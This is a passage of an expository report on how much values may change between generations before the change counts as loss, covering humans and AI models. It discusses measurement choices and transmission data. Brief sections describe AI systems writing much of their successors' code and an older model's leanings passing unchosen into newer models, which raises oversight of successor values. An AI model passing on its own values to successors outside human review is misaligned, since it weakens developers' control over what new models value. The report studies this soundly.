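# How Much Values May Change Between Generations Before the Change Counts as Loss

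## What value drift is and what a limit on it would have to do

Value drift is any change over time in what a person, a population or an artificial intelligence (AI) system values. Parents and children disagree about religion, sex, work and the treatment of animals, and over a few centuries such disagreements can add up to a different moral outlook. Something similar happens when a company replaces an AI model (the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude) with a new one that may answer moral and political questions differently. There is continuity if the successor's values still carry on the predecessor's, even in altered form, and loss if the predecessor's values have been replaced. The problem is whether anyone can say, on principle, how much change turns continuity into loss.

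### Definition and causes

"Value drift" is more useful here as a neutral term for any change in values, though many people use it only for unwelcome change, such as an AI system slipping away from what its designers intended. If the definition made all drift bad, we couldn't ask which changes count as loss. The neutral sense can also be made precise. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the late stage of training in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. At intervals during that stage, they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. A second model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and the average probability of each stance served as the model's "value" on the topic. Drift is the later probability minus the earlier one. In one of their runs, the probability of a pro-immigration answer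 rose by 0.15, which measures how much the model changed but not whether the change was good.

The term "value drift" covers different stretches of time. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses it for the gap between a simulated person's first two conversations and that person's whole conversation history. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 articles on getting AI to act in line with human values and sorts changes by speed. What matters in a situation can shift from one decision to the next, the goals of the people a system serves change more slowly, and a society's values change over years, decades or centuries. A limit on drift between generations concerns parents and children, or successive birth cohorts, and in AI a model and its replacement.

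Values change for at least three kinds of reasons. One is learning, where a person revises their values after encountering an argument or a fact. Someone who comes to believe that fish feel pain may give up fishing even though nothing else in their life has changed.

Circumstances can also change while a value stays the same. McKinlay and colleagues use the example of duelling. Men once fought duels when another man threatened their honour, but many countries now outlaw the practice. People still understand honour as a value, but they act on it differently. So whether the end of duelling counts as drift depends on whether one tracks the abstract value or the conduct it used to call for.

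Values can also change by chance, including through copying errors. Children pick up a parent's habits but misread the reasons for them, or a custom dies out because the few families who kept it moved away. The economist Robin Hanson worries, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, that cultures with too little variety and too little selection drift too much, and that digital minds made in our image could inherit the problem. Bhatia and colleagues found what looks like a small case of such drift. They trained the same base model on two popular public datasets, neither of them built to teach a view on immigration. Training on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the rise very early in training. Training on synthetic instruction-following exercises hardly changed neutrality but increased support. They attribute the first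 result to the fact that the recorded conversations were with GPT-3.5, an older model prone to neutral, refusing replies. If that is right, a trait passed from an old model to new ones without anyone choosing it.

Most large changes have a mix of these causes. Historians still argue over how much the abolition of slavery owed to moral argument, how much to economics, and how much to revolt and war.

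### Why neither zero nor unlimited drift will do

The simplest limit, zero drift, would have forbidden the abolition of slavery. The main European colonial powers permitted slavery in 1750 and had all outlawed it by 1900, which was a large drift in the neutral sense. This one case is enough to reject the rule, even if most moral change in history was not improvement. The rule would also make sense only if the generation that set it had made no serious moral mistakes, and no generation has good grounds for believing that about itself.

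Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that human values change with social and environmental conditions, so an AI system aligned to a static objective may fail as norms shift. As awareness of sustainability grows, for example, a system may need to rank it above other values in its decisions. McKinlay and colleagues add that organisations find old systems hard to remove, so an outdated one may stay in place long after the people around it have changed their minds. The extreme case is value lock-in, where values no longer respond to new arguments or circumstances.

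Having no limit is no better. If any amount of change counts as continuity, then even a successor that despises everything its predecessor cared about has carried on its predecessor's values, and the word "continuity" no longer distinguishes anything. An online discussion titled *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* includes a deliberately absurd version of the permissive view, in which nobody should much mind if machines kill us all within ten years, because nobody can guarantee that future humans will keep our values. One commenter objects that Hanson expects AI descendants to start out somewhat like us and to keep many of our traits. Whether such descendants would be acceptable heirs is a separate dispute, but the caricature is still useful because it shows the error of concluding that any drift is fine from the fact that some drift is inevitable.

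### Why the question is now practical for AI

The same commenter remarks that drift is a worry about humans and AIs alike, but that AI makes it urgent because everything about AI changes faster. The pace at which models are replaced supports this. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview five months later, in April 2026. Commercial pressure keeps the cycle short because providers compete on capability and cost, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out, and so always have reasons to retrain, redirect or retire what they sell. Sometimes a provider puts a different model behind the same name, so customers may get a successor without noticing.

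*The Moving Target* (2026) compared the scores of openly released chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks across 40 transitions from one generation to the next. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with a rough reference of about 2 for chance variation. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Trust scores don't directly measure a model's values, but these results are evidence against the assumption that each release keeps the good conduct of the last and adds to it.

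AI also does a growing share of the work that produces the next model. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. At OpenAI, AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation by mid-August, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By November, they were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

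No model yet develops its successor alone. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up a minimal part of what the agents write. It is hard for outsiders to judge how far this automation has gone. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, the GPT-3.5 case suggests that an older model's leanings can reach a newer one through recorded conversations alone. A model that writes the code, runs the experiments and checks the results has more ways to pass on its leanings.

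If a developer replaces its model every six months, fifty model generations fit into 25 years, about the length of one human generation. Small changes in values from one model to the next could therefore add up quickly.

### The sorites problem

The natural proposal to let each generation's values change a little, but not a lot, runs into the sorites paradox. Philosophers usually credit this puzzle, named after the Greek word for a heap, to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain cannot turn something that is not a heap into one. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and repeating this harmless-looking step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap either.

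Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists what an argument needs in order to have this form. There must be a series ordered along some dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours in the series must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first member and false of the last. A line of generations can meet all of these conditions. Let the word be "carries on the founders' values":

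- Generation 1 carries on the founders' values.
- If one generation carries them on, so does the next, because the two barely differ.
- Therefore generation 1,000 carries them on.

If generation 1,000 rejects everything the founders held dear, the argument still implies that it carries on their values, so drift has no limit. The argument also works in reverse. Generation 1,000 plainly does not carry on the founders' values. Generation 999 barely differs from it, so it does not either, and the same steps eventually rule out generation 2, which changed hardly anything. That brings back the zero limit. Unlimited drift and the zero limit therefore both follow from the premise that one small change never makes the difference.

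An informal version, the "forced march", better matches the situation of someone who has to approve successors one at a time. An official approves the second model because it is so similar to the first, then the third because it is so similar to the second. After approving the fortieth, the official has no obvious reason to refuse the forty-first.

Most theorists of vagueness think the paradox has a solution, but they disagree about what it is. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot discover. On their view, there is a last generation that carries on the founders' values, but nobody could identify it, which would be a reason for a cautious regulator to stop well short of the doubtful region. Supervaluationists hold that there is a band of borderline cases, and that a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise.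 On this view, "Some generation is the last to carry the values on" is true, although no statement that names a particular generation as the last is true.

Both camps reject the premise that a small step never matters, so the paradox does not prove that limits are impossible. But neither camp supplies a number, and whoever sets the limit has to justify it by something other than the meaning of the word "continuity". Laws routinely set limits this way. Many countries fix the voting age at 18, although a person's judgement does not suddenly change on that birthday. Legislators have reasons to draw a line and to put it somewhere in the late teens, but the exact age is a choice. A limit on value drift could be principled in this modest sense without marking a natural boundary.

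### Four tests for a limit

The literature on value drift has no agreed standard for judging a proposed limit. This report provisionally uses the following four tests, each of which addresses a difficulty already described.

1. There is a reason for putting the limit where it is. A cap of 10%, chosen because 10 is a round number, fails.
2. People can measure whether a successor has exceeded it, and two people with the same data would reach the same answer.
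3. It holds up over many generations, including when every generation uses its full allowance.
4. It gives defensible verdicts on historical changes that we know something about.

It may be possible to measure a shift in values without being able to justify a limit on it. The stance probabilities of Bhatia and colleagues are easy to compute, and when two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand, they agreed with the automatic classification 92% of the time. But a reason to care about a shift of 0.15 in answers about immigration, rather than 0.05 or 0.5, would have to come from outside the measurements.

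A cap on the change in each generation has trouble meeting the demand for durability. If values are measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and may move 2 points per generation, fifty generations of change in the same direction will cross the whole scale without breaking the rule. Among people, this takes about 1,250 years, and the rule might look sound for all of recorded memory. Among models replaced every six months, it takes 25 years.

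History is the most awkward of the four, because someone has to judge the past changes. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a podcast interview, Hanson says that changes in values typically end a fight between factions, and the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be glad of the result. He asks how far anyone can trust those stories, which is a fair question for people who grew up on the winning side. The best reply is probably to rely on cases where something besides victory supports the judgement. Enslaved people objected to slavery while it was still legal, and some left written testimony, so the case against it does not rest on the word of later generations.

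The test also needs cases of loss. The spread of Nazi ideology among young Germans in the 1930s is an obvious candidate, and a limit that allowed it as readily as abolition would be of little use. But both were large changes, so a rule based only on the size of a change may have trouble distinguishing them. A cap on total change tight enough to stop fifty small steps from crossing the scale might well have stopped abolition too.

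## Choosing which values to track and how to measure the distance

A cap of 2 points per generation is meaningless until someone decides what the points measure. That requires two decisions before collecting any data. The first is the level of description, such as whether to track a liking for particular songs or for music in general. The second is the measure, which is the formula that turns two generations' answers into a single number. Either decision can make a large drift look small, even with the same answers from the same people.

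### Levels of description

The music example comes from a conversation between Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Someone's liking for a song can be described at increasingly general levels, as a liking for that song, its genre, music, or anything like music, meaning some difficult and expressive activity that rewards skill and that people enjoy. At each level, someone can dismiss losses at the levels below. The song may disappear so long as people still like hip hop, and hip hop may disappear so long as people still like music. Hanson is bothered that no principle determines where to stop.

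How broadly we describe values can determine how much drift we measure. Suppose 80% of parents listen to hip hop and 95% listen to music of some kind, while among their children the figures are 10% and 95%. Drift is 70 points for hip hop and zero for music, and both figures are correct. Broad descriptions usually give smaller drift because they ignore substitutions within a category. An official who wants to approve a successor therefore has a motive to describe values broadly, and an opponent has a motive to describe them narrowly.

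Grace replies that there is a principle: you have reason to preserve whatever you value. This is a good answer for someone who knows what they value. Grace likes broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to like other foods instead, but would mind having no food to enjoy. So the right level for Grace is enjoyable food, and that is a fact about Grace rather than a choice made by whoever runs the survey.

Measurement works less well for more abstract values. Hanson says an observer can infer people's values from their choices only for options close to the ones they have actually faced. Nobody has had to choose between a future with music and a future with some unfamiliar art that serves the same purpose, and Hanson finds no strong intuitions about such cases. One reader in the discussion *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* answers that human experience has a lasting core, and lists a child's laughter,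 music, stories, spring sunshine on the skin and a good meal. This list mixes general values with specific ones. People would still enjoy a good meal after a complete change of cuisine, but they would lose sunshine on the skin if they moved underground.

*Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values* quotes a passage in which Hanson also puts the problem in terms of causes, asking which of the many influences that made you who you are you embrace and which you reject as random error. Someone could embrace all of them, including the accidents, or could say that their only real value is to do well in natural selection, both genetic and cultural, and that everything else about them is error. Under the first answer any change in values would be a loss, and under the second no change would be, provided the descendants flourished. These answers again give a limit of zero and no limit at all,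 so a usable limit needs a description of values somewhere between them.

A report could describe a value at more than one level. In the example above, a hip hop fan who also cares about music in general has lost something, though not everything, and the report could give one figure for hip hop and another for music in general. Choosing the levels before looking at the data matters more than how many there are, because afterwards everyone knows which level favours their side.

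### Schwartz's ten values as a fixed level

Many psychologists use one list of values for everybody. The most widely used list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His paper *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in life. Security and independence fit this definition, but a preference for blue ties does not. Schwartz derived ten values from three things every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival of the group.

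| Value | Central goal |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with |
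| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society |

The list forms a circle, with security next to power. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The two broad conflicts are between openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. The ten scores are therefore not independent evidence of drift. If a generation comes to value stimulation more, it will probably value tradition less.

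To test the scheme, Schwartz and collaborators in 44 countries asked 25,863 people, mostly teachers and students, to rate 56 specific values such as "wealth" and "obedient". They checked whether the ratings clustered as the theory predicts. The two broad oppositions appeared in 96 and 94 of the 97 samples, but all ten values formed separate clusters in only 29%. In another 39%, eight values formed separate clusters and the other two shared one.

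Even this well-tested list has no natural number of values. Schwartz treats the boundaries between neighbouring values as a matter of convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), and said researchers could merge these into ten, four or two to suit their purpose. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz describe researchers combining neighbours among the ten because they could barely separate them statistically.

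How finely a survey divides values can matter a great deal. The 2012 revision splits security into personal safety and the stability of society. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared more about the stability of society were much more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict this view. A generation could therefore come to care less about personal safety and more about the stability of society, and have very different politics, while its overall security score stayed the same.

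The ten values also leave out which beliefs and customs people are committed to. A country that converted to a new religion four generations ago might score as high on tradition as it did before the conversion, since its people again respect the customs they grew up with. The priests of the old religion would not have considered that continuity. Anyone who uses Schwartz's list to set a limit has decided, perhaps without noticing, that replacing one faith with another needn't count as drift.

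### Final and instrumental values

Perhaps a measure should track only final values, which people hold for their own sake, and ignore instrumental ones, which they hold as a means to something else. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that much ancient worship was practical. A worshipper of Apollo who learned that worship brought no benefits might give it up without regret. On this view, when Apollo's cult ended, people changed their means but lost no final value.

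Hanson objects that people often can't tell which of their goals are ends and which are means. They might want profits so that others will like them, or want to be liked because it helps them make profits. Grace concedes this but is still sure that a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows would lack whatever matters. That seems right, and it shows that people can judge extreme cases without a full list of their final values. It helps less with setting a limit on how much values may change, because most of the cases a limit has to cover are not extreme.

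Researchers also can't recover the distinction between ends and ways of behaving from questionnaires that mark it with nouns and adjectives. Schwartz listed some values as nouns, to suggest ends, and others as adjectives, to suggest ways of behaving, and found no sign of the division in people's answers. In an earlier study, 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values in both forms and gave virtually the same ratings each time. This is only a weak argument against the distinction itself, because changing "obedient" to "obedience" doesn't show what people want obedience for.

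Checking one value against another has limits too. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes someone who loves buying dresses but also wants space in the bedroom. The person can discover that these desires conflict, but that doesn't settle which one should give way.

For now, anyone setting a limit probably has to track the goals people report. Some of the drift they measure will only reflect new ways of pursuing the same ultimate goals, so the figures will tend to overstate how much people's ultimate goals have changed.

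### Four measures of change

Suppose five parents rate the importance of obeying religious rules on a scale from 0 to 10, and their grown children do the same. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| | Parents | Children: decline | Children: shuffle | Children: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Family 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Family 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Family 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
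| Family 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Correlation with parents | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The change in the average is the children's mean minus the parents' mean. It is −4 in the decline and zero in the other two outcomes.

The change in rank order concerns whether the parents who score highest among parents have the children who score highest among children. The usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 (a complete reversal) through 0 (no relationship) to 1. If *p* is a parent's score, *c* the child's, and *P* and *C* the two averages, then

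r = Σ(p − P)(c − C) / √[Σ(p − P)² × Σ(c − C)²]

The formula subtracts each generation's average before comparing scores, so a fall that is the same in every family doesn't affect the correlation. In the decline, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 10, which gives a perfect correlation of 1 although the average has fallen by 4 points. In the shuffle, the five products on top are −2, 0, 0, −2 and 4, which add up to zero, so the correlation is 0 although the average has not changed. Some researchers first replace the scores with ranks, which makes no difference to these results.

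The change in spread measures how much more or less people differ within one generation than within the other. In the divergence, the parents' scores run from 4 to 8 and the children's from 2 to 10, and the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) doubles. A rule that capped how far the average could move at 1 point would reject the decline and allow the shuffle, and a rule that required a correlation of at least 0.8 would do the opposite. Both rules would allow the divergence despite the wider spread.

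The right measure depends on whose values are supposed to continue. A society loses nothing in the shuffle, because the same convictions survive in the same proportions, though in different households. The parent in family 4, who hoped to pass on a faith, would still see a loss. A limit on a society's drift therefore needs the average and the spread, while the correlation mainly helps in studying what passes from parent to child. Surveys that question a fresh sample each time, such as the World Values Survey, can supply only the average and the spread. The drift scores that Bhatia and colleagues computed for language models are also changes in an average.

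The average importance of a value can stay stable while individuals' scores appear to change. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of Schwartz's ten values. The average importance of conformity hardly changed, yet the correlation between people's conformity scores in 2008 and 2020 was only 0.43. Across the nine values, the correlation had already fallen to 0.53 after one year and fell only to 0.44 over the next eleven. Much of the apparent change is probably inconsistent answering, so requiring a high correlation would wrongly flag people whose values had not changed.

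### Distance between value profiles

A fourth measure compares people's value profiles, which are lists of their scores on several values. One method is to square the difference on each value, add up the squares and take the square root. Another is to correlate the two lists, which shows whether two people have the same priorities. If a parent gives benevolence 8, security 6 and power 2, and the child gives them 6, 4 and 0, the distance is about 3.5 but the correlation is 1. The child may care less about all three values, or may just tend to give lower scores. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) offers a reason to prefer the correlation: most actions serve some values at the expense of others, so the relative importance of their values guides people.

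A high correlation between a parent's and a child's value profiles can mislead, because both may resemble the profile typical of their country. Döring, Makarova and colleagues (2017), in *Parent-Child Value Similarity in Families with Young Children*, studied 261 Swiss families with children aged seven to nine. They rescaled everyone's answers to the same average and spread, which removes the habit of giving high or low numbers, and then correlated each parent's profile with the child's across the four broad groups of values. The average correlation was 0.53. When they subtracted the typical Swiss profile from each parent's profile, it fell to 0.09. In 157 German families, it fell from 0.46 to 0.06.

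Parents and children were alike mostly because both resembled the rest of the country, where the typical adult puts caring for others well above status and success. The children resembled the national profile (0.80 in Switzerland, 0.71 in Germany) more than they resembled their own parents. This is a poor result for a family that wants to pass on something distinctive, but it is evidence of continuity for a society, since the children had adopted the country's priorities before they were teenagers. A similarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two strangers from the same country would be.

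Anyone measuring the distance must also decide whether to weight all values equally. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. That is some reason to give extra weight to a predecessor's most important values, because a change in them is more unusual and probably means more. But these weights play down changes in values the predecessor cared little about. If the successor raises power from last place to first, the distance would mainly reflect the drop in the values that power displaced, although the new desire for domination might be the most alarming part.

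### When the judge drifts too

The standards used to score answers can change as well as the values themselves, and the measured drift then combines both changes. In a survey of values, people judge themselves. In other studies, a panel or an AI model classifies what others have written, and a later panel may be stricter or more lenient than an earlier one.

An experiment on research ideas shows how easily this can happen. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to complete two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained seven research ideas, which participants scored for overall quality from 0 to 10 and on eight criteria such as originality and clarity. An AI system had generated six of the ideas. The seventh summarized a published paper and was identical in both surveys, but participants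 did not know that an idea would be repeated. Between the surveys, the team tuned the system's automatic evaluator to match the participants' first ratings, then used it to pick six ideas for the second survey from the same pool of 100 candidates.

The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first, which looks like a modest success for the tuning. But the score of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. To correct for this, the team took each participant's change on the AI ideas and subtracted that participant's change on the unchanged idea:

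corrected gain = (AI ideas, second survey − AI ideas, first survey) − (unchanged idea, second survey − unchanged idea, first survey)

The average corrected gain was −0.16, so the improvement had vanished.

The experiment shows that the raw gain of 0.29 was not good evidence of improvement, which nobody would have known without the repeated idea. The results are too uncertain to conclude that the tuning failed, or even that the researchers had become more generous. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.44-point rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes no change, and the interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes a true improvement of 0.29. Individual judgements were noisier still. A participant's score for the same idea would have had to move by about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, before one could confidently call it a real change of mind.

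Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight participants gave each criterion when forming their overall score. If the same is true of judgements of values, shifts in a judge's standards may distort comparisons of priorities less than comparisons of absolute scores.

The same correction would work for values. Researchers could keep a set of old answers and have each new judge score them again, without knowing which ones are old. Suppose judges in 2025 give the 2025 answers an average of 60 for tolerance, and judges in 2050 give the 2050 answers an average of 70. The apparent drift is 10 points. If the 2050 judges give the 2025 answers an average of only 55, they are 5 points stricter, and the corrected drift is 15. This assumes that the judges are equally strict with old and new answers. It also requires many old answers, because a single one would be as noisy as the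 repeated idea at Duke.

If the judge is an AI model, researchers can instead keep a copy of the old model and use it throughout. Its standards would stay fixed, but it might misread expressions or causes that emerged after its training. Scoring both sets of answers with both the old and new judges would at least show whether the result depends on the choice of judge.

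## Measuring how much human values change in a generation

To judge whether a corrected drift of 15 points in tolerance over 25 years is large, we need to know how much tolerance usually changes in that time. Studies of ordinary human change could supply the comparison. Some compare children with their own parents, and others compare a whole country at different dates. The two methods can give conflicting results, because a faith may die out in many families while converts keep its churches full.

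### How values pass from one person to another

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman adapted ideas from evolutionary biology to customs and beliefs. Their models distinguish children's learning from their parents (vertical transmission), children's learning from other adults such as teachers (oblique transmission), and learning between people of the same age (horizontal transmission). The mix of these routes affects how fast a culture changes.

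Vertical transmission, from parents to children, changes a population slowly. Suppose one couple in a village invents a new way of mourning the dead, and only their own children learn it. If they have two children, two people in the next generation follow the custom, as many as before, and it can spread only as fast as the family grows. A teacher with 30 pupils a year could pass it on to most of the village within a decade. Vertical transmission also keeps old customs fairly safe, since a parent who abandons one affects only one household.

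This is why vertical transmission is known as the most conservative route, though it only partly deserves that reputation. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, describe it as a stabiliser of culture. But they add that oblique transmission can also preserve traditions when a like-minded community influences each child, although it can bring rapid change when one teacher or celebrity influences many. The conditions that best preserve a society's values can therefore make it harder for a family to preserve its own. For example, an atheist couple in a devout village may well fail to pass on their atheism, while the village's faith continues after them.

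How much people learn from their parents depends on where they live and what they are learning. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning* cites an estimate that the Aka, a foraging people in the Central African Republic, learned more than 80% of their cultural traits from their parents, though researchers dispute such figures. Tamariz and colleagues gave a 27-question survey to 1,905 students at an Australian university and to 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. The table shows how strongly students' answers correlated with those of their parents and friends.

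| | Parents and students | Friends and students |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Politics | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Environmentalism | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Health habits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Screen use | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Social life | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Reading | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Students resembled their parents far more in religion than in anything else, and hardly at all in how much they enjoyed music or reading. The parent-child correlations for religion and politics are close to those Cavalli-Sforza and collaborators found among American undergraduates and their parents about forty years earlier (0.57 and 0.32). Religion has declined greatly in both countries since then, so the correlation can stay stable while the average changes a lot.

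These correlations don't show how much parents teach. Children also inherit their parents' genes, and twin studies suggest that genes account for more of the similarity in religion and politics as people get older. Friends may be alike because they chose each other. Some children change their parents' minds, particularly about the environment.

Tamariz and colleagues also estimated how much of each trait came from people outside the family and friends. They split each scale at its average and modelled a student's chance of scoring above it. For religiosity, the chance was 10% if neither parents nor friends were religious. Religious parents added 42 percentage points and religious friends 18, for a total of 70%. For right-wing politics, the chance started at 14%, and right-wing parents added 19 points and right-wing friends 21, for a total of 54%. In the model, then, almost half of the students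 with right-wing parents and friends are on the left. Something else influenced them, perhaps teachers, the media or their own thinking.

### Parents, teenagers and grown children

The highest transmission rates come from surveys of teenagers who still live at home. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* analysed a 2019 survey of 1,811 pairs of one American parent and one child aged 13 to 17. Among Republican parents, 81% had a teenager who was Republican or leaned that way, and 89% of Democratic parents had a Democratic teenager. The figures for religion were similar, at 82% for Protestants, 81% for Catholics and 86% for parents with no religious affiliation.

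These figures fall as children grow up, because many Americans change or leave their religion between 18 and 29. In a 2015 survey, Pew asked adults about the religion of the people who had raised them. The retention rate, or the share of people who still had the affiliation they were raised with, was 79% for those from Protestant-only homes, 62% for those from Catholic-only homes, and 62% for those from homes with no religion.

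*Religious switching* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reported lower rates for 2023 and 2024, 70% for Protestants and 57% for Catholics. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the 2015 figures leave out people from mixed homes, who made up about a fifth of adults and were much less likely to keep their parents' affiliations. Among people with one Protestant and one Catholic parent, 38% became Protestant, 29% Catholic and 26% unaffiliated.

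The amount of change measured also depends on how broadly researchers define their categories. Although 70% of Americans raised Protestant remain Protestant, only 44% still belong to the denominational family they were raised in, such as Baptists or Lutherans. A Lutheran bishop and a sociologist of religion could therefore disagree about whether most of these people had kept their childhood faith.

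Some values may also reappear later in life. Johnson, Mortimer and Heckhausen (2020) compared what adults wanted from their jobs with what their parents had wanted more than two decades earlier. The children's values were most closely associated with their parents' when the children were in their late thirties, and were more similar when the children were going through career uncertainty or change. Children may learn their parents' views of work early but not draw on them until they are useful.

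The wider research on work values is more mixed. Across 30 studies from 11 countries, with a combined sample of 19,987, both mothers' and fathers' values moderately predicted their children's, and likeness to the father fell as children got older. But the children's median age was only 18, so the pooled results are weak evidence about a revival at 38. Comparing generations is safest when both answered at the same age, because otherwise some of the measured drift will only be the difference between being young and being middle-aged.

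### Separating the family from the times

A parent and child may agree only because most people around them hold the same view. In a town where 90% of adults and 90% of teenagers belong to one church, a randomly chosen adult and teenager will match, meaning both belong or neither does, 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If parents and their own teenagers also match 82% of the time, there is no sign of family influence.

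Researchers therefore compare real parent-child pairs with random ones, made by matching each child with someone else's parent. Random pairs share a country and a period but not a home, so their likeness reflects the climate of the time, which this literature calls the *Zeitgeist*. The extra likeness of real pairs reflects whatever families have in common. Tamariz and colleagues randomly re-paired the students and mothers in their study 10,000 times. Real pairs were clearly more alike than random ones in religion, politics, environmentalism and health, but in few other respects.

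Schönpflug and Yan (2012), in *The Role of Parental and Child Motivation in the Intergenerational Transmission*, studied 109 families in eastern Germany and 107 in and around Shanghai, all with a child of about 15. To measure the local climate of values, they grouped unrelated participants into random families. They averaged each child's answers with those of the next child's mother and the father of the child after that. After allowing for this climate, they found that German mothers passed on individualistic values such as achievement and independence. In the Chinese families, fathers had more influence, so there is no general answer to which parent transmits values.

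The similarity between parents' and children's values can shrink a great deal when researchers allow for the values typical of their society. In studies of adolescents cited by Döring and colleagues, it sometimes fell to zero. Among the younger Swiss and German children in their own study, the more parents wanted their children to care for other people rather than seek success and power, the more the children's values resembled their parents'. This link became stronger after the same adjustment. Age seems to matter too. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,055 real pairs of Chinese parents and children with random pairs. The real pairs were more alike overall, but as the children entered adulthood, values such as achievement followed general social trends more closely.

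Pew's political figures allow a rough version of the same check. Among Democratic parents, 89% had Democratic teenagers, so at most 11% had Republican ones. Among Republican parents, 81% had Republican teenagers. Teenagers with a Republican parent were therefore at least 70 percentage points more likely to be Republican than those with a Democratic parent. A national mood that affected every family equally could not produce this gap, but part of it may come from neighbourhoods, schools and churches, which families share and random pairs do not.

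### What is left after five generations

Retention rates look reassuring until they compound. If a share *r* of each generation keeps an affiliation, and nobody who leaves or descends from a leaver ever returns, the share left after *n* generations is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times:

share left = rⁿ

At the Protestant rate of 79%, the share of family lines still in the group falls to 62% after two generations and 31% after five. At the 62% rate of Catholics and the unaffiliated, it falls to 38% and then 9%. A 17-point difference in the rate therefore leaves the Protestant share more than three times as large after five generations. The share halves after ln(0.5) / ln(r) generations, where r is the rate, which is just under three generations at 79% and about one and a half at 62%. With 25 years to a generation, half of the Catholic lines would end in about 36 years.

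Small errors in a retention rate compound over generations. Smith and colleagues found that 73% of people who grew up without a religion were still unaffiliated, compared with 53% in 2014. After five generations, 21% would remain unaffiliated at the newer rate and 4% at the older one, so a single survey is a poor basis for predicting what a family will believe in 125 years.

The assumption that nobody returns also overstates the loss. Some grandchildren of lapsed Catholics come back to the Church, and some people with no Catholic ancestors join it. A calculation for a whole population has to count the people who join or return as well as those who leave.

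### When outsiders join

The simplest way to include them is a two-state chain. Each generation consists of people with a religion and people without one, and everyone's chance of being in either state depends only on the state of the home they grew up in. Call the unaffiliated share *u*, the chance of staying unaffiliated *s*, and the chance that someone from a religious home becomes unaffiliated *j*. Then

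next u = s × u + j × (1 − u)

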